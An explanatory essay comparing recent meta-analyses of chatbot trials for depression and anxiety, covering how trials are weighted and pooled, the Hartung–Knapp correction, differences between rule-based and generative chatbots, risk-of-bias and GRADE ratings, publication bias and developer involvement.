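Two reviews from autumn 2026 found similar benefits for depression but very different ones for anxiety. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found average benefits of 0.41 for depression and 0.44 for anxiety across four trials with university students. A month later, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found average benefits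 of 0.40 for depression but only 0.03 for anxiety across ten trials of CBT chatbots. No trial is in both sets.

### How a meta-analysis weights trials

A plain average would let a trial of 40 people count as much as a trial of 400. Reviewers instead give each trial the weight

w = 1 / (v + τ²).

Here v is the variance that chance adds to the trial's result, roughly 4/N for N people in two equal groups. The other term, τ² (tau squared), is the variance of the true effects across trials. A common-effect model sets τ² to zero, on the assumption that every trial estimates the same effect. A random-effects model allows the true effect to differ between trials with different chatbots and patients, and estimates τ² from how much the results vary.

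Suppose a trial of 40 people finds a benefit of 0.8 and a trial of 400 finds 0.2. With common-effect weights, the larger trial gets 91% of the weight, and the average benefit is 0.25. Random-effects weights with a τ² of 0.08 reduce its share to 67% and raise the average to 0.40.

The choice of weights also changes the result in Yuan and colleagues' review. Their random-effects average for depression is 0.40, but combining their published subgroup results with common-effect weights gives about 0.26. The largest of their ten trials, with 487 people in Malawi, found a benefit of only 0.07, and it counts for much less in the random-effects model than in the common-effect one. The random-effects model is more sensible for such different chatbots, but if small trials exaggerate the benefit, it also gives that exaggeration more weight.

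### How much the trials differ

Reviewers call variation in the true effects heterogeneity. They often report I², the share of the variation in results that chance doesn't explain. In Yuan and colleagues' review, I² was 68% for depression. This shows that the trials' results varied more than chance would produce, but not how far apart the true effects were.

A prediction interval answers that more directly by estimating the range in which the true effect of a new, similar trial would fall:

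average ± t × √(τ² + SE²).

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that allows for the small number of trials. With τ² at 0.090, SE² at 0.014 and t at 2.31, the interval around the average of 0.40 runs from −0.34 to 1.15. The confidence interval, from 0.17 to 0.62, is much narrower because it reflects only the uncertainty in the average.

If true effects follow a bell curve with these figures, roughly nine in ten are above zero, so a new chatbot would probably have a positive effect even though the prediction interval includes zero. Gong (2026) pooled 29 trials of CBT chatbots and found a similar range for depression, from −0.13 to 1.23, around an average of 0.55. At follow-up, the average was 0.32 for depression and a non-significant 0.19 for anxiety.

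Some prediction intervals are too wide to be useful. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, 2025) found an average benefit of 0.30 in 14 trials, with a prediction interval from −0.85 to 1.67. A new generative chatbot could therefore be seriously harmful or better than almost any known treatment for depression. The midpoint of the interval is 0.41 rather than 0.30, so the interval and the average seem to come from different statistical models.

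### Why one correction removed a significant benefit

In late 2026, the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* published a review of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots, selected from 19,475 records. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports the review's finding that chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 (interval 0.02 to 0.41) and anxiety by 0.14, though the interval for anxiety just included zero (−0.02 to 0.31). Negative affect improved moderately, while positive affect did not improve significantly, the reverse of what the Flourish trial found.

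When the reviewers recalculated the depression interval with the Hartung–Knapp method, it ran from −0.04 to 0.46. The average was still 0.21, but the benefit was no longer statistically significant.

The ordinary method extends the interval 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, and the standard error here is about 0.10. This treats τ² as known, but reviewers have to estimate it from a small number of trials. If their estimate is too low, the interval is too narrow.

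The Hartung–Knapp method makes two changes. It first recalculates the standard error from how widely the trials' results are scattered around the average:

SE = √[ Σ w(y − m)² / ((k − 1) × Σ w) ],

where y is each trial's result, m is the weighted average and k is the number of trials. It then replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution, which depends on k. The table works backwards from the published intervals, assuming that all 20 trials measured depression.

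| Method | Standard error | Multiplier | Distance on either side of 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 1.96 | 0.20 |
| Hartung–Knapp | 0.12 | 2.09 | 0.25 |

Most of the widening therefore came from how much the results varied. If only ten trials measured depression, the multiplier would be 2.26 and would account for more of the widening.

The correction raises the p-value from about 0.03 to about 0.09, which weakens the evidence but doesn't reverse it. The new interval still includes a benefit of nearly half a standard deviation. The size of the average benefit matters more than whether the p-value is below 0.05. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5, a benefit of 0.21 standard deviations is about one point, which few patients would notice.

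The same method doesn't always remove a benefit. In Yuan and colleagues' review, the recalculated standard error was almost unchanged, so the interval for depression widened only slightly, to between 0.14 and 0.66. It still excluded zero because the average was also further from zero.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, pooled 11 trials and found an average benefit of 0.46. They report p = 0.01 and a Hartung–Knapp interval that includes zero. These can't both come from the same calculation, because an interval that includes zero means p is above 0.05. I² was 87% and fell to 60% when they left out one trial.

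### The reviews side by side

The oldest review in the table, by He, Yang and colleagues (2023), covers trials up to May 2022, before ChatGPT. Its figures come from *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews. *Effectiveness of AI-driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among Young People*, by Hang, Wu and colleagues, covered people aged 12 to 25. The 2025 published version lists Yi Feng as first author. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, by Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), aimed to compare the two kinds of chatbot.

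Positive numbers mean that the chatbot group did better, and the brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

| Review | Date | Trials | Chatbots | Comparison groups | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 2023 | 32 | All kinds | Nothing, information, attention or another treatment | 0.29 (0.20 to 0.38) | 0.29 (0.21 to 0.36) |
| Hang and colleagues | 2025 | 16 | AI-driven, young people | – | 0.60 | – |
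| Zhang | 2025 | 14 | Generative or partly generative | Anything except a chatbot | 0.30 (0.004 to 0.59), all symptoms combined | Included in the combined figure |
| Du and colleagues | December 2025 | 15, two not randomised | Rule-based or generative | Nothing, a book or human care | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.48) | 0.33 (−0.03 to 0.69) |
| Huang and colleagues | June 2026 | 11 | AI-driven | – | 0.46 | – |
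| Gong | 2026 | 29 | CBT | – | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
| Shao and colleagues | October 2026 | 3 for depression, 4 for anxiety | All kinds, students | Waiting list or e-book | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60) |
| Yuan and colleagues | November 2026 | 10 for depression, 8 for anxiety | CBT, mostly rule-based | Waiting list, book or usual care | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
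| The 20-trial review, in Yesil | Late 2026 | 20 | Generative | Mixed, including other chatbots | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |

Some of these averages combine very different trials. Zhang's 14 trials include Therabot and the Hong Kong trial of a chatbot and a nurse hotline. They also include a chatbot for people on an English-speaking course and a trial in which doctors used ChatGPT's answers to explain knee surgery to patients. Feeling less nervous about an operation is a benefit, but it is weak evidence about whether a chatbot can treat depression.

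### Different trials

Reviews of nearly the same question can include very different trials. Gong found 29 trials of CBT chatbots, and Yuan and colleagues found ten. Yuan and colleagues left out pilot studies, people under 18 and trials whose comparison group used an AI chatbot, which probably explains part of the gap. Their review also doesn't include the Therabot trial, although Therabot delivers CBT and the participants were adults with symptoms. This may be because they needed average scores at the end of treatment, and the Therabot paper reports changes in scores.

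These choices matter most for anxiety. Shao and colleagues included the Kai trial in their average, but Yuan and colleagues did not. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their anxiety result was weak because only one of the ten trials used exposure, in which people gradually face what they fear. That is plausible, since exposure is a standard treatment for anxiety disorders. But in the Therabot and Kai trials, anxiety improved more with a chatbot than on a waiting list, so the choice of trials could also explain much of the difference between the two reviews.

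Agreement between reviews is stronger evidence when they use different trials. The reviews by Yuan and colleagues and by Zhang both include a trial of XiaoE, a Chinese chatbot for depressed students, so any error in that trial affects both averages. Shao and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues found almost the same benefit for depression in separate trials, but their agreement can't correct for faults that the trials share, such as relying on self-rated symptoms.

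A trial can also enter a review twice if its researchers publish two papers on it. Shao and colleagues treated both papers on Kai as one study. Counting the 995 students in one and the 977 in the other as separate samples would give the same people double weight.

### Rule-based and generative chatbots

Du and colleagues found a larger average benefit for depression with generative chatbots than with rule-based ones, but only the benefit for rule-based chatbots was statistically significant. This difference in significance doesn't show that the older, rule-based technology works better.

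| Outcome | Rule-based | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51), 8 studies | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55), 3 studies |
| Anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37), 8 studies | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76), 5 studies |

The interval for generative chatbots on depression is so wide because it comes from only three studies, so the standard error has to be multiplied by at least 4.3 instead of 1.96. When Du and colleagues compared the two kinds directly, generative chatbots did better by 0.10 on depression, but the interval ran from 0.57 worse to 0.75 better, so the data can't show which kind works better. They conclude only that robust evidence for generative chatbots is lacking.

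Yuan and colleagues found nearly identical benefits for depression from eight rule-based chatbots (0.25) and two generative ones (0.27). But reviewers disagree about which chatbots are generative. Yuan and colleagues class XiaoE as generative, while Shao and colleagues describe it as built with Rasa, a toolkit for chatbots that identify what a user wants. Shao and colleagues describe another Chinese chatbot, XiaoNan, in the same way, yet Yuan and colleagues class it as rule-based. Reclassifying XiaoE as rule-based would leave only one generative chatbot in the comparison.

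Yesil warns that health systems may be paying extra for language models when rule-based chatbots achieve "equivalent clinical trajectories". The worry about cost is reasonable, but none of these comparisons is precise enough to show that the two kinds of chatbot are equivalent.

### Different people

Reviews also disagree about who benefits. Yuan and colleagues found a much larger reduction in depression among young adults (0.58) than among middle-aged adults (0.17), and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.004). Du and colleagues found no clear effect of age.

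The first result, an apparent advantage for young adults, seems to depend on which age group one trial was placed in. Yuan and colleagues define young adults as people aged 18 to 29, and their table lists participants in the Malawi trial as 18–29. But their young group has only four trials, and its high average is possible only if the Malawi trial is in the other group. Moving that trial to the young group changes the two averages to about 0.25 and 0.26, calculated from the published subgroup results, so the advantage disappears.

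### Results by comparison group

The recent chatbot reviews don't consistently show a larger benefit when chatbots are compared with a waiting list than when they are compared with another treatment. We would expect that difference, and the review by Firth and colleagues found it for apps. The table gives the benefit for depression.

| Review | Waiting list or nothing | Book | Usual or human care | Another chatbot |
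|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.33) | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.76) | 0.09 (−0.21 to 0.39) | – |
| Du and colleagues, rule-based only | 0.29 (0.01 to 0.57) | 0.24 (−0.98 to 1.45) | 0.33, too few studies for an interval | – |
| Shao and colleagues | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) | – | – | −0.17 (−0.91 to 0.58) |

In Yuan and colleagues' review, chatbots appear to beat self-help books by more than they beat a waiting list, though reading a self-help book is unlikely to be worse than waiting. The two averages come from different groups of trials, which also differed in their chatbots and participants. The waiting-list average comes from three trials, and the Malawi trial contributed 487 of their 814 participants. The five trials with books were small, and most recruited students.

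The intervals in the first row are also too narrow. Their widths match a common-effect calculation, although the paper describes a random-effects model throughout. The three waiting-list trials had an I² of 87%, so an interval that accounted for the variation between their results would be much wider.

The only pooled result against another chatbot, in the last column, comes from two British trials that compared MYLO, a rule-based problem-solving program, with the 1960s program ELIZA. MYLO did slightly worse on both depression and anxiety. With two trials, the Hartung–Knapp multiplier is 12.7, so the interval includes a large difference in either direction. Both trials predate modern language models.

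A network meta-analysis can compare treatments that no trial has tested against each other. If a rule-based chatbot beats a waiting list by 0.3 in some trials and a generative one beats a waiting list by 0.5 in others, the indirect estimate is that the generative one is better by 0.2. The variance of this indirect estimate is the sum of the variances of the two direct estimates, so it is less precise than either. *Effectiveness of Conversational Agents for Depression and Anxiety* (Yang, Chui and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this method to types of chatbot, human support and dose (how much treatment people get).

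The subtraction is valid only if the two sets of trials are alike in everything else that affects the result. If one set recruited distressed patients in 2025 and the other healthy students in 2018, the 0.2 difference could come from the participants. The effect of dose is even harder to isolate this way, because trials with longer programmes usually differ in other ways too. The Mindsurf trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning participants to extended access.

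### Risk of bias and certainty of evidence

A pooled average can't be more trustworthy than the trials behind it, so reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias, usually with a Cochrane tool called RoB 2. It covers how researchers assigned people to groups, whether people departed from the planned treatment, whether data are missing, how researchers measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively. A trial with a serious problem in any of these areas is rated high-risk overall.

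In the review of 20 generative-chatbot trials, reviewers rated 14 at high risk of bias, four as raising some concerns and two at low risk. In the 2023 review by He and colleagues, 13 of 32 trials were rated at high risk. These ratings don't show how far each result is from the truth. They also don't show that the newer trials are worse, because different reviewers apply the rating tools differently.

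Du and colleagues rated all the randomised trials in their review at low risk of bias in outcome measurement because the trials used validated questionnaires. But people who know they have the chatbot can still give rosier answers on a validated questionnaire, which Shao and colleagues counted as a recurring concern.

Reviews can also include results from trials with missing data. Yuan and colleagues used data from 31 Woebot users and 25 people in the e-book group, the 56 students who finished the trial out of 70 randomised. Dropout was uneven between the groups, so the trial's result may be biased, which could also bias the pooled average.

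Reviewers use the GRADE system to rate the certainty of the whole body of evidence on an outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers can then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency between trials, imprecise results or signs of unpublished trials, or because the trials studied people or treatments too different from those in question.

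Yuan and colleagues rated the evidence as low for both depression and anxiety. Shao and colleagues rated it low for comparisons with a waiting list or e-book and very low for comparisons with another chatbot. Ratings in the 20-trial review ranged from low to very low. A low rating means the true effect may differ substantially from the average, in either direction.

More participants wouldn't necessarily raise the evidence rating. *Efficacy of prescription-eligible digital health applications for depression and generalized anxiety disorder* pooled 17 trials of German health apps with 3,869 people and found an average benefit for depression of 0.49, with a fairly narrow interval (0.32 to 0.65). The reviewers still rated the evidence as very low because most participants rated their own symptoms knowing which group they were in, many dropped out, and results varied between trials.

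### Unpublished trials and unreported outcomes

Publication bias arises when trials with good results are more likely to get published. If five teams test the same useless chatbot and only the one with a lucky result publishes it, even a reviewer who makes no mistakes will find a benefit.

Small trials are the most likely to go unpublished, because they need a large estimated benefit to reach statistical significance. Egger's test therefore checks whether the less precise trials in a review show larger effects. In Yuan and colleagues' review of depression, they did (p = 0.031), which is consistent with the gap between the review's random-effects average of 0.40 and its common-effect average of about 0.26. Small trials could also show larger effects because their researchers chose more suitable participants or supervised them more closely. Trim-and-fill, a second method, found no missing trials,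 but neither method is reliable with only ten trials.

Du and colleagues found no sign of publication bias with Egger's test (p = 0.40). Their fail-safe N, the number of unpublished trials with no effect needed to make the result statistically nonsignificant, was 920, far above the usual benchmark of 85. This is much less reassuring than it sounds, because the calculation is based on hidden trials that average zero effect, when some may have found harm, and it concerns only statistical significance. Far fewer hidden trials could shrink the benefit from 0.28 to a size too small for patients to notice.

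Reviewers can also miss an unreported outcome in a published trial. For example, a reviewer who pools only depression and anxiety results has no reason to notice that the main Kai paper's abstract omits substance use, a planned primary outcome. Yuan and colleagues rated most of their trials at low risk of selective reporting, and Du and colleagues judged that all of theirs reported the planned primary outcomes.

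The same problem can affect the reviews themselves. Zhang registered the plan in September 2025, while revising the paper and six months after the search for trials ended. Du and colleagues registered theirs in advance but later changed the entry criteria and added rule-based chatbots, which turned out to be the only single type of chatbot with a significant result. Neither case shows that the reviewers were looking for a particular answer, but an outsider can't rule it out from the registration.

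### Trials run by developers

Companies have been closely involved in this research since the first Woebot trial. Company employees or officers also helped run the Flourish, Kai and Limbic Care trials and the comparison of generative and rule-based versions of Woebot. University teams built and tested Therabot and Rosie, and the Child Mind Institute tested its own journaling app. A university or charity may hold no shares in a company that would profit, but its researchers still want their years of work to succeed.

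Some reviews also have links to companies. Yi Feng, the corresponding author of Hang and colleagues' review, works at Lingxin AI in Beijing. Du and colleagues list two affiliations, one of which is the company Beijing Yuxin Technology.

Even in a randomised trial, a developer can influence the result without falsifying anything. It can compare its chatbot with a waiting list instead of a good workbook, measure ten outcomes and emphasise the best three, or stop measuring before the benefit fades.

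Defenders of these trials can reply that developers fund most early trials because nobody else has the software, the money and a reason to test it. If reviewers excluded those trials, little evidence would remain, and companies would have less incentive to test their products. Developers also sometimes publish disappointing results, as when Limbic's researchers reported that its app did no better than a workbook. The Mexican trial of Mindsurf, run by economists who declared no conflicts, found an overall benefit of about 0.3, close to several of the pooled averages.

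This is a good reason to include developers' trials, but it doesn't show that these trials are free of bias. To measure any bias, reviewers could record who funded each trial, who employed its authors and who analysed the data, then compare the results. Yuan and colleagues, Du and colleagues, and Zhang compared trials by features such as age, duration or human help, but not by developer involvement.

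There may also be too few trials to tell whether developers and outsiders find different benefits. If five of Yuan and colagues' ten trials came from developers and five from outsiders, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 0.24. The difference would have to be about 0.7, which is larger than the average benefit itself, for the review to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For now, an independent team can learn more by repeating a developer's trial with the same chatbot and a stronger comparison group.
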